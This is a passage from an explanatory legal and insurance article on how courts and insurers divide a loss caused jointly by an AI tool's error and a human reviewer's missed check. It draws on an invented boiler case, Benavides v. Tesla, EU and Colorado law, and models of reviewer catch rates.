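# Apportioning blame and insurance cover when an AI error and a human reviewer's lapse cause a loss together

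## How a loss from an AI error and a missed check reaches someone who pays

In a joint loss, an AI system makes an error, the person assigned to check its output misses it, and the loss would not have happened without both failures. Many organisations are exposed to such losses because they use AI to draft reports, procedures, calculations and decisions, and have a person approve the result before anyone acts on it. When a bad result gets through and hurts someone, tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) determines who owes the victim money, and insurance law determines whether an insurer has to pay it. In the United States, both are mainly state law and differ between states.

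The AI vendor is the company that builds or sells the AI system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work, and the reviewer, usually one of the deployer's employees, checks the output. The victim may have no connection with any of them. The vendor and deployer normally have their own insurers, under contracts with different terms. There can also be several companies on the vendor's side. *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, an article by SDV Law, a firm that acts for policyholders, lists as possible defendants the developer of the underlying model, the platform provider that builds it into a product, the company that deploys it and the end user.

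### The boiler example

In an invented case, a maintenance contractor uses a generative AI system, bought from a software vendor, to draft a procedure for servicing the boiler in an apartment building. The draft omits a check of the pressure-relief valve, which lets steam or water escape before the pressure becomes dangerous. The manufacturer's manual lists the check. The contractor's supervisor, whose job is to compare such drafts with the manual, approves this one without opening the manual. A technician follows the procedure and so doesn't discover that the valve is stuck. The boiler bursts and injures a tenant, whose damages come to $1,000,000.

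The contractor is the deployer, the supervisor is the reviewer and the tenant is the victim. The loss reaches those who pay in four steps. First, the tenant is injured. Next, a court decides who is liable and for how much, or the parties negotiate a settlement with a court's likely decision in mind. Each liable party then asks its insurer to pay. Finally, the insurers set the following year's premiums, partly based on what they have paid. The split between the AI's error and the supervisor's lapse matters at every step, though for different reasons.

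### Injury

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. The Ninth Circuit's *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined*, a model jury instruction for employment cases, explains the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. It gives the example of a car crash in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Each lapse might be a but-for cause of the collision.

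The boiler case has the same structure. If the AI's draft had included the valve check, the technician would have found the stuck valve. If the supervisor had opened the manual, the supervisor would have added the missing line. Either change would have prevented the harm to the tenant, so both failures are but-for causes. Neither failure would have caused any of the damage alone, so at this stage it makes no sense to say that each caused half of it.

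A careless reviewer can still escape liability under this test. Under California's standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), conduct does not count as a cause "if the same harm would have occurred without that conduct". The tenant's lawyers therefore have to show that a proper check would more likely than not have caught the omission. If the odds are no better than even, the judge must rule for the defendant, according to a decision that the Judicial Council quotes. This is easy to show in the boiler case, because the manual lists the check and the supervisor only had to read it. If the AI had instead made a subtle error of a kind that most diligent reviewers would miss, skipping the review would have been just as careless, but it probably would not have caused the injury, so the loss would not be a joint one.

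### Liability

Any harm has many but-for causes, some of them remote. The tenant would also have escaped harm if the building's owner had hired a different contractor, or if the boiler had never been invented. Courts therefore require proximate cause as well, meaning that a cause must be close enough to the harm to carry liability. Deciding what is close enough is partly a policy judgement about how far responsibility should extend.

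The Illinois Courts' *Proximate Cause* (2021) tells jurors that a proximate cause need not be the only, last or nearest cause, and that it is enough if it combines with another to produce the injury. Similarly, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant "cannot avoid responsibility just because some other person" or event was also a substantial factor in the harm. So the vendor cannot escape responsibility merely because the supervisor had the final check, nor can the contractor merely because the software made the first mistake. The California wording applies only to negligence claims; a claim that the vendor sold a defective product would need a modified version.

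The AI system cannot pay for the loss, since it is not a legal person and owns no property. Blame for its error has to fall on a company, which may be the vendor, for designing the system badly, or the contractor, for using it without proper safeguards.

A company is also liable for the supervisor's lapse. Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, and the victim does not have to prove that the employer did anything wrong. The Supreme Court of California has explained that the doctrine concerns who should bear the cost of injuries that come with running a business. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* adds the practical reason that the employee often cannot pay. The employee remains personally responsible under another California jury instruction, which the law firm Nakase Wade reproduces in *California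 Jury Instruction CACI 3700 Introduction to Vicarious Responsibility*. But a tenant with $1,000,000 in damages has little to gain from pursuing a supervisor's savings.

As a result, the line between AI and human matters less in court than one might expect. Suppose that each defendant pays only its own percentage, and that a jury puts 50% of the fault on the vendor, 30% on the supervisor's lapse and 20% on the contractor itself for leaving the supervisor too little time. The contractor owes $500,000. If the jury had put 20% on the supervisor and 30% on the contractor, the contractor would still owe $500,000. Its bill changes only when fault moves between it and the vendor, at $10,000 for each percentage point. (States divide damages in different ways, and in some of them the tenant could collect the whole sum from either company.)

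Paige Cheasley of the insurance broker Gallagher describes the deployer's position in much the same terms. Interviewed in *When AI gets it wrong, the company holds the bag* (Urosevic, 2026), Cheasley said that the company with the customer relationship has to "own it", and that whether it can recover anything from its AI provider is a separate matter behind the scenes. Cheasley compared an AI error to a mistake in an Excel spreadsheet that produces a wrong final number. The comparison is fair for what the contractor owes the tenant, but it works less well for what the contractor's insurer owes the contractor, because insurers do not ordinarily write exclusions for spreadsheets.

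### Insurance cover

In the traditional numbering that Monash University's *Third-Party Insurance* sets out, the policyholder is the first party, the insurer is the second, and a person with a claim against the policyholder is the third. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own loss. The owner of the apartment building might have such a policy on the boiler and could claim under it for the wreckage. Third-party insurance, also called liability insurance, pays what the policyholder owes to someone else. The tenant's claim reaches the contractor's insurer through the contractor's liability policy.

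The contractor's policy is most likely a commercial general liability policy, the standard liability cover for businesses. The insurer promises to pay sums that the policyholder becomes "legally obligated to pay as damages". The Supreme Court of California (2005) has read those words to mean money ordered by a court. The policy applies to bodily injury and property damage from an accident. Its completed operations cover is for firms such as contractors, plumbers and repair shops whose defective work hurts someone after they have finished the job and left, according to the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. If the AI had played no part, the tenant's injury would be the sort of loss the contractor bought the policy to cover.

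The vendor may be less well insured. Many technology companies hold "errors and omissions" policies, which cover customers' financial losses when software fails. SDV Law notes that these policies generally exclude bodily injury, so the vendor would also need general liability cover.

An exclusion is a term that removes a kind of loss from cover. The policyholder must first show that the loss falls within the policy's basic promise. The insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read exclusions narrowly. The Supreme Court of California states these rules in *Garvey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Co* (1989). *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a standard exclusion for injury "arising out of" generative AI, which insurers have been able to add since January 2026. By November 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) was reporting that AI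 exclusions were spreading.

Suppose the contractor's policy has an AI exclusion. The court in the tenant's lawsuit divided fault among the parties, but the insurer has to separate the AI's omission, a cause the policy excludes, from the supervisor's careless approval, a cause it covers. The exclusion depends on what caused the injury, so it does not help to know that the contractor is answerable for the supervisor, or even at fault for both failures.

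*State Farm v. Partridge*, a California case from 1973, shows how apportioning blame differs from deciding insurance cover. The Supreme Court of California retold its facts in *Garvey*. A man filed the trigger mechanism of his pistol to give it a hair trigger. He then went hunting jackrabbits at night from his vehicle, and as he drove over rough ground waving the gun, it went off and injured his passenger. He had done both careless things himself, so there was no fault to divide between him and anyone else. His insurer accepted that his car policy applied. His homeowner's policy covered his carelessness with the gun but excluded injuries "arising out of the use" of a motor vehicle, so the court had to treat his two acts as separate causes.

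The court held that the homeowner's policy applied as well, because the filing and the driving were independent of each other and both were proximate causes of the injury. The boiler contractor could not be sure of the same result. Courts have other rules for combined causes, and the contractor's two causes are harder to separate because the supervisor's lapse was failing to notice the AI's omission.

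The court in *Garvey* also warned against applying the reasoning of *Partridge* to first-party property insurance. Liability cover draws on tort law ideas such as fault and duty. A property policy is a contract about physical events such as wind, lightning or explosion, and the usual task is to find the most important of them. The building owner claiming for the wrecked boiler does not need to show that anyone was careless, and the owner's insurer and the contractor's insurer could assess the causes of the same explosion under different rules.

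The contractor has more at stake in this sorting than in most arguments over percentages. In court its share can move by a few points, but under the policy the insurer usually pays either the whole $500,000 or nothing. If the insurer pays nothing, the contractor must pay, and if it cannot, the tenant may not be paid in full. The contractor also has reason to make opposite arguments, blaming mainly the AI's omission in its dispute with the vendor and mainly the supervisor's lapse in its dispute with its own insurer.

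### Next year's premium

Insurers base premiums on estimates of future losses. They often begin with class rating, charging one rate to all applicants who share certain characteristics, and then adjust for what they know about the individual firm. A boiler contractor's premium therefore depends a good deal on what insurers have paid in claims for other boiler contractors.

Premiums also affect how careful people are. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. If the contractor has full cover at a flat price, it saves money by giving the supervisor two minutes for each procedure instead of twenty, and the insurer carries most of the extra risk. An insurer can counter this by charging more to firms that review badly, provided it can tell which firms those are and how much bad review adds to losses. For that, it needs claim records that separate the AI's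 errors from the reviewer's lapses. Claims in which supervisors approved drafts unread give the insurer a reason to base premiums on the quality of review, while AI errors that no reasonable reviewer would catch are a reason to base them on the choice of tool. The insurer can't justify either change from a claim file that records only a boiler injury and a payment of $500,000.

An AI error can also spread further than a reviewer's lapse. One supervisor's haste affects one contractor's jobs, but a model that leaves out the valve check for one contractor may leave it out for many. Lyons describes a miscalibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire defective run and turn one bad unit into thousands of identical claims. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* summarises an industry report that describes a wider risk, in which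 a single AI failure causes losses for thousands of policyholders at once. Insurers depend on most of their customers not having losses at the same time, so they have reason to charge more per dollar of expected loss from a shared model than from scattered human lapses.

They have little past experience to work out either figure from. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only deploy AI rarely appear. A Gallagher survey that Urosevic cites is a poor guide to how often deployers have losses, and a worse one to how often a reviewer's lapse was part of the cause. One in five insurance industry respondents said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year, which seems to conflict with the study, but a broker with hundreds of clients would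 count towards that figure with a single claim.

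## How courts split damages between the AI vendor, the firm and the reviewer

Before a jury in the boiler case could assign percentages of fault, it would have to find that the contractor breached a legal duty, and that the vendor either did the same or sold a defective product. It would also have to find that each failing was a but-for cause and a proximate cause of the explosion. These earlier steps matter most to the vendor, because it owes the tenant nothing if it wins at any of them, and can still argue for a small share if it loses them all.

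### Breach of duty and defective products

A contractor that services boilers must take reasonable care not to injure the people who live near them, and a supervisor who approves a procedure without opening the manual has not taken that care. The contractor may also have been careless itself, for instance by allowing two minutes for each review. The jury compares the contractor with a reasonably careful one, whatever tools either of them uses, so it doesn't matter here that a machine wrote the draft.

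The tenant could bring two kinds of claim against the vendor. A negligence claim concerns the vendor's conduct, including whether it tested the tool on boiler work, what it did when earlier customers reported missing steps, and what it told buyers. A product liability claim concerns the tool itself. In its strict form, the vendor can be liable even if it took every reasonable care, provided the tool was defective when the vendor supplied it and the defect caused the injury.

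Florida courts use two tests for a defective design, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) set out in an order in a lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, either in its intended use or in some other use that the maker should have foreseen. Under the risk-utility test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The tenant's lawyers might point to a version of the drafting tool that compares each draft with the manufacturer's manual and blocks any draft with a missing step. The vendor would reply, correctly, that Florida law does not require a manufacturer to sell the safest design possible. It could add that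 its tool met industry standards, which a court would treat as favourable but not conclusive evidence.

Whether an AI-written procedure counts as a product is less certain. Mukherjee and Chang point out in *Operational Agency* (2026) that the leading summary of American product liability law covers "tangible personal property", while a separate summary imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Software does not fit neatly under either. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after readers picked and ate poisonous mushrooms. It distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which it likened to a compass. A servicing procedure that a technician follows line by line seems closer to the chart. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida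 let product claims over a chatbot app proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

Until more courts rule, a tenant would plead both negligence and product liability. A client who lost only money because of a bad AI-drafted report would have a harder time, since product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial loss. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes keeping ordinary product rules for AI used as a simple tool. When a person carries out an AI's recommendation, Yao would borrow from professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation, which is liability for careless false information that others rely on. The boiler procedure could fall into either category, depending on how much planning the contractor left to the tool.

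Yao notes that California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system, including the vendor and the firm, from arguing as a standalone defence that the AI acted on its own. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault, and a vendor would use those arguments against a careless reviewer.

### When a missed check frees the vendor

The tenant must next show that each failing caused the explosion. On the facts so far, both are but-for causes. But if the contractor's technicians had been skipping the valve check for years, and would have skipped it whatever the procedure contained, the AI's omission made no difference and the vendor owes nothing.

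If both failings made a difference, the vendor's best remaining argument is that the supervisor's lapse was a superseding cause, a later act so unforeseeable that the law no longer holds the defendant responsible for the result. The vendor would say that it supplied what everyone understood to be a draft, and that the harm came from a professional who approved it unread.

This argument usually fails, because an act must be hard to foresee to supersede an earlier one, and it is very easy to foresee that people will fail to check things. An omission by the tool reaches a boiler only if a reviewer misses it, so a vendor that guards against omissions is guarding against reviewers' lapses. The plaintiffs in the Autopilot case similarly argued that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that a user's conduct would free the manufacturer only if it was "highly unusual, extraordinary,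 or bizarre".

The vendor's position is much better if the supervisor knew about the error. Suppose the supervisor noticed that the valve check was missing and left it out anyway to save half an hour per visit. The AI would still have introduced the omission, but someone with full knowledge and authority would have adopted it. A court could reasonably find that this decision displaced the vendor's error as the cause of the loss, or that the error was no longer a but-for cause, because a supervisor willing to skip the check might have struck it from a correct draft too.

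Cases where a customer misuses the tool despite warnings are harder to decide. If a vendor tells customers that the tool is unsuitable for pressure equipment and blocks such requests, but the contractor disguises a boiler job as something else, that is close to the kind of use a vendor need not plan for. A line at the foot of the screen saying that the AI can make mistakes protects the vendor much less. It gives the contractor notice, which may raise the contractor's share of the blame, but it is also evidence that the vendor expected errors and relied on customers to find them. Vendors can also argue that some dangers need no warning. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, takes that position on distracted driving, and a vendor could say the same about signing a safety procedure unread.

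In medicine, the learned-intermediary rule lets some manufacturers rely on a professional's judgement. A drug's maker owes its duty to warn to the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and decides whether the risk is worth taking. A maker that warns the doctor adequately has met that duty, even if the doctor passes nothing on. The Supreme Court of Florida applied the rule in *Felix v. Hoffmann-LaRoche* (1989), which concerned an acne drug that causes birth defects. The rule limits the maker's duty and is separate from superseding cause, but the result for an injured patient is much the same, because the claim against the maker fails and the patient must look to the doctor for damages.

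The vendor of an AI tool that reads scans would have a fair case under this rule if it had told radiologists which tumours the tool tends to miss, though a vague warning might not be adequate. The rule covers only failures to warn, so it would not help a vendor whose tool was defectively designed. Outside medicine, California has a comparable rule for suppliers of hazardous materials, who can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn end users. The boiler vendor would have trouble relying on that rule, because the contractor knew about boilers but had no particular knowledge of what the software left out.

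### Dividing the fault and collecting the money

Suppose the vendor's arguments fail, and the jury also hears that the tenant went past a "keep out" sign into the boiler room to fetch a bicycle. The jury assigns 30% of the fault to the vendor, 60% to the contractor and 10% to the tenant. The damages are still $1,000,000.

Jurors have no formula for setting these figures. They weigh how badly each party behaved and how directly that behaviour led to the harm. They may have to compare the supervisor's carelessness with a defect in a product whose maker was not careless. Yao recommends using the log of exchanges between the user and the AI as the main evidence. In the boiler case, the log might show that the supervisor had the draft open for forty seconds, or that the tool had flagged the valve section as uncertain.

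Comparative fault divides responsibility for a harm by percentage, so the tenant's own 10% comes off the award, leaving $900,000. Who has to pay it depends on the state. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage, while joint and several liability lets the tenant collect the whole $900,000 from either company. Many states compromise between the two, and a common approach makes a defendant jointly liable only if its share of fault reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%. A few places, including Maryland, Virginia and North Carolina, keep contributory negligence, under which a victim with any share of the fault generally gets nothing.

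| Rule | Most the vendor can owe | Most the contractor can owe | Tenant collects, both solvent | Tenant collects, vendor insolvent | Tenant collects, contractor insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Joint liability only at 50% or more | $300,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $300,000 |
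| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

(The table leaves out insurance, which may pay even if the company itself cannot.)

If both companies can pay, the choice among the first three rules doesn't change what each one finally pays in most states. A vendor that has paid the tenant $900,000 under joint and several liability can claim $600,000 back from the contractor, a right known as contribution. The exceptions are the states that divide contribution equally among the defendants, where each company would end up paying $450,000 despite the jury's percentages.

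The rules produce different results when someone at fault is insolvent, a realistic worry with AI vendors because many are young companies. The tenant bears the vendor's unpaid $300,000 under several liability, and the contractor bears it under joint and several liability. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute from 1977, divides the unpaid share among everyone else at fault, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. With the contractor 60% at fault and the tenant 10%, the tenant would absorb about $43,000 of the vendor's share and the contractor about $257,000, bringing the contractor's total to about $857,000.

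Joint and several liability can be hard on a solvent defendant with little fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example with damages of $100,000 in which one defendant is 1% at fault, another 98% and the victim 1%. The victim could collect $99,000 from the defendant who is 1% at fault. Thresholds avoid that result, but a small change in fault near the threshold can greatly change what a defendant owes. If the boiler jury had put 50% on the contractor and 40% on an insolvent vendor, the contractor would owe the tenant $900,000. With 49% on the contractor and 41% on the vendor, it would owe $490,000, a difference of $410,000 for one percentage point. However, mock jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues rarely moved their figures across such a threshold.

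Thresholds also apply to victims. Many states bar victims from recovering damages if their own share of the fault reaches 50% or, in some states, exceeds it. A tenant with a 10% share would not be barred, but a reviewer who is also the victim may be. If a self-employed boiler engineer approved the AI's draft without reading it, followed it and was burned, a 60% share would bar the engineer's claim against the vendor in those states.

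The table's last row slightly understates what the tenant might recover. In Maryland, contributory negligence is a defence to a negligence claim but not to a strict product liability claim. The tenant might therefore lose against the contractor because of the bicycle but still recover from the vendor, if the court accepted that the tool was a product.

### The supervisor's share and the contractor's share

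The 60% in the example combines the supervisor's fault with the contractor's own. The jury might have put 45% on the supervisor, for approving the draft unread, and 15% on the contractor, for rushing reviews. The contractor is vicariously liable for the supervisor's share, so under several liability it still owes $600,000.

Courts generally treat an employer and the employee it answers for as a single party. This matters in states where a defendant must cover other parties' shares once its own share of fault reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, neither 45% nor 15% reaches it, but the combined 60% does, so the contractor would be liable for the insolvent vendor's share as well as its own.

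Outsourcing the review changes the outcome because a company is not normally vicariously liable for an independent contractor, meaning a person or firm that controls how it does its own work. If the boiler company had paid an outside engineer to check its AI drafts, and the engineer had approved this one unread, then on the same findings the engineer would owe $450,000 under several liability and the boiler company only $150,000. If the engineer had no insurance or money, the tenant would collect a total of $450,000 from the boiler company and the vendor, half of what the tenant would get if the reviewer were an employee. A 50% threshold for joint and several liability would not help the tenant, because no party's share of fault reaches it.

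Hiring an outside engineer may not protect a deployer from liability. Courts treat some safety duties as too important to delegate, and a company with such a duty stays liable however carefully it chose the engineer. It may also be liable for choosing badly.

### What the vendor's contract can undo

The court's percentages determine what each company owes the tenant, but the contract between the vendor and the contractor can change who finally bears the loss. Nguyen and colleagues largely leave the division of liability between an AI system's developer and its deployer to contract law, reasoning that two corporations are well placed to negotiate it, either before any harm or in a settlement afterwards. That may be true of a bank buying from a large software company, but a boiler contractor who clicked to accept standard terms probably didn't negotiate them.

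A disclaimer, one of several kinds of contract term vendors commonly use, withdraws promises about the software, such as a promise that its output will be accurate. It limits what the contractor can claim for its own losses, such as refunds to customers. The tenant never agreed to the disclaimer, so it does not block the tenant's $300,000 claim against the vendor.

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse. If the contractor has promised to indemnify the vendor for claims arising from its use of the tool, the vendor pays the tenant $300,000 and then claims that amount from the contractor. The contractor ends up paying $900,000 and the vendor nothing, even though the jury put 30% of the fault on the vendor. But if the contractor is insolvent, the vendor's right to reimbursement is worth little.

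A liability cap limits what the vendor will pay the contractor, often to the past year's fees. Suppose the cap is $20,000 and the state uses joint and several liability. The tenant collects $900,000 from the contractor, which is easier to find than the vendor. The contractor then claims the vendor's $300,000 share. If the cap covers this claim, the contractor gets $20,000 and bears the other $280,000.

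Courts do not automatically enforce all of these contract terms. They often require very clear wording before they let a company be indemnified for its own negligence, and many states restrict such indemnities in construction contracts, though a software licence may fall outside those statutes. Even so, a deployer cannot judge its exposure well from its likely percentage of fault alone. It also has to read its vendor's terms, and its insurer has reason to do the same.

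### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest verdict so far to divide fault between an automated system's maker and the person who should have been watching it arose from a Tesla crash near Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged for at least part of the trip. He dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

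McGee settled with the victims before trial, according to Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025). The case against Tesla went ahead on strict liability alone. The plaintiffs identified three missing features: a restriction keeping Autopilot to the kinds of road it was built for, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

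Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said that McGee had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision. McGee had admitted that paying attention would have avoided it. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that people ran that stop sign with or without Autopilot, and one acknowledged having no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers.

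Judge Beth Bloom had already considered the sole-cause argument in June 2025, in the order that set out Florida's design tests, and let the case go to a jury. In her view, McGee's admission of carelessness did not make him the only proximate cause. The plaintiffs also had evidence that Autopilot's design contributed to his carelessness. Their experts said the design made drivers complacent, and McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to behave like a "copilot" that would stop for obstacles. If that was right, Autopilot partly caused the inattention of the driver who was supposed to supervise it, and it would be odd for that inattention to relieve Tesla of liability.

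In August 2025 the jury found that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reported. The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Florida juries can assign a share to someone who has settled and is no longer a defendant, and Florida uses several liability for most claims.

The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, and Tesla has to pay him 33% of that, or $23.1 million. Tesla also owes $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's death, according to CBT News. Its compensatory damages come to $42.6 million, which implies total losses of about $129 million. McGee's 67% is roughly $86 million, of which the victims get only what they received in the settlement. Under joint and several liability, they could have pursued Tesla for McGee's share too.

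The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, more than four-fifths of the $243 million total. The fault percentages may affect this award too. Tesla says Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory award after the reduction for McGee's fault, which would make the cap about $128 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million in losses, it would be about $387 million, and the award would fall under it.

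Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending after supporting briefs in July. In one of those briefs, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-minded legal group, argues that punitive damages are inappropriate when a maker has met industry standards and someone else bears most of the fault. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The main trade association for American property and casualty insurers signed the Chamber's brief, which argues against making manufacturers the insurers of every injury involving their products.

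The verdict weakens a vendor's argument that a careless reviewer frees it from liability. McGee was speeding and pressing the accelerator, a more active contribution than approving a document unread, and the jury still held Tesla partly responsible. The boiler vendor would stress that its customer was a professional with the manual to hand, whereas McGee was an untrained consumer. That difference could well increase the contractor's share of the fault, but it is a weak reason to reduce the vendor's share to zero.

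It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The driver in that case was a plaintiff and had been drinking. Jurors may be more willing to blame a manufacturer when the plaintiff isn't the person who failed to pay attention.

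As of 2026, no court appears to have published a judgment that divides damages by percentage between the maker of an AI tool and a professional who relied on it. The best-known case of a professional missing an AI's errors is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao treats the case as a failure of professional reliance, and the judge found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. But the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty for misconduct in court rather than awarding damages, and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, was not a party, so the case offers little guidance on what share a vendor would bear.

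### Europe's directive and Colorado's statute

In the European Union, a vendor has less to gain from blaming the reviewer. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, imposes strict liability and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts are still working out whether software counts as one. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

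Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. In the boiler case, the supervisor's failure to open the manual is such an omission. The vendor would therefore owe the tenant the whole loss, less any reduction the directive allows for the tenant's own carelessness. On the jury's figures that is $900,000, compared with $300,000 under American several liability. The vendor could then seek the contractor's share from the contractor under national contribution rules, but would carry the risk that the contractor could not pay.

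When two or more businesses are liable under the directive for the same damage, such as the maker of a finished product and the maker of a component built into it, they are jointly and severally liable. A deployer that only uses the tool is not normally liable under the directive, so the tenant would have to sue the contractor under national negligence law. Contract terms cannot exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

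The directive also makes causation easier to prove. If a product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, a court must presume that the defect caused the damage. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that what is to be presumed is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. In the boiler case the omission is visible on the page, so the tenant would need little help from the presumptions to show what went wrong. They would help more if an AI system had produced only a score and nobody could explain how it reached it.

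Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. The directive does not cover a company's lost profits or property used only for business. If the explosion had wrecked a contractor's work van, the contractor would have to rely on national law and the vendor's terms.

Colorado's 2026 law replacing its earlier AI Act takes a different approach, for a much narrower set of cases. According to Nguyen and colleagues, section 6-1-1707 applies to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law over consequential decisions that automated technology materially influenced. It divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Suppose an employer's screening software wrongly marks down applicants over 50, and the manager who should review the rejections approves them in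 bulk. If the developer is 40% at fault, it is responsible for 40%. The manager's lapse would presumably count toward the employer's 60%.

The boiler tenant could not use this provision, since a burst boiler has nothing to do with discrimination. Colorado's general fault rules would apply, and these also mostly follow several liability. For the same AI error and the same lapse by the supervisor, a vendor could therefore owe 30% of the loss in Denver and, if the tool reached the market after the directive's start date, all of it in Dublin.

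## How much a reviewer can catch, and how jurors assign the blame

The boiler jury did not calculate its figures of 30%, 60% and 10%. Researchers can measure some of what the jurors had to guess, including how often an AI tool errs and how often reviewers catch its errors. They have also begun to study how jurors assign blame when an AI system is one of the things that failed.

### Review as a serial check

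Suppose a large contractor has an AI tool draft 10,000 procedures a year, and supervisors check every one. A dangerous procedure reaches a technician only if the AI writes it and a supervisor then misses it, so the two rates multiply:

expected loss = outputs × AI error rate × (1 − catch rate) × chance of injury × damages

The catch rate is the share of the AI's dangerous errors that reviewers find. Suppose 1% of the AI's drafts are dangerous, which comes to 100 dangerous drafts a year. Supervisors who catch 90% of them let 10 through. If one in 20 of those injures someone, and each injury costs $1,000,000, the contractor can expect an average of half an injury a year, or a loss of $500,000.

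If the tool made half as many errors, five dangerous procedures would get through instead of 10, saving $250,000. The result would be the same if supervisors missed half as many errors, catching 95% instead of 90%. If the contractor makes both improvements, the expected loss falls to $125,000, so the second saves only half as much as the first. Either a perfect tool or perfect review would remove the whole $500,000. There is therefore no obvious way to divide the loss between the AI and the supervisors.

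*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar structure, based on the main US food-aid programme. The AI flags suspect cases and a person corrects them, so a correction requires both stages to work. The researchers started with an 80% success rate at each stage. When they cut either rate to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reached the target using only the cases that the AI flagged, compared with 21 when they raised either rate to 100%.

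The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but a better tool can make reviewers less careful. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial summaries drafted by another AI. The researchers set the time for checking every line at 27 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 600 minutes, so a full check saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common. The experiment does not directly show how people behave, but a supervisor who hasn't seen a bad draft for months has a similar reason to skim. If the contractor's new tool halves the error rate to 0.5% and the supervisors' catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, the expected loss is still $500,000.

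Cost would not justify the boiler supervisors checking less carefully. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes, costs $20, and removes 90% of the $500 expected loss from an unchecked procedure. Checking would be worthwhile until the AI's rate of dangerous errors fell below about one in 2,250 procedures. However, the supervisor doesn't pay the damages and may have a queue of drafts to clear.

### Dividing one loss between two necessary faults

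The same overlap occurs within a single joint loss. Both failings were but-for causes of the tenant's injury, so each accounts for 100% of the loss under that test. The two figures can total 200% without contradiction because the test establishes only whether each failing was necessary for the loss and doesn't divide the loss between them.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the gains from cooperation, divides the loss by assigning each contributor its average marginal contribution. The calculation adds the contributors one at a time, records how much each changes the total loss, and averages the results over every possible order.

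The calculation for the boiler case starts with a correct draft, a careful supervisor and no loss. If the AI's error comes first, the loss stays at zero because a careful supervisor would catch the error. The supervisor's lapse then adds the full $1,000,000. If the lapse comes first, it adds nothing because the draft is still correct, and the AI's error then adds the $1,000,000. Across the two orders, each failing adds an average of $500,000, a 50/50 split.

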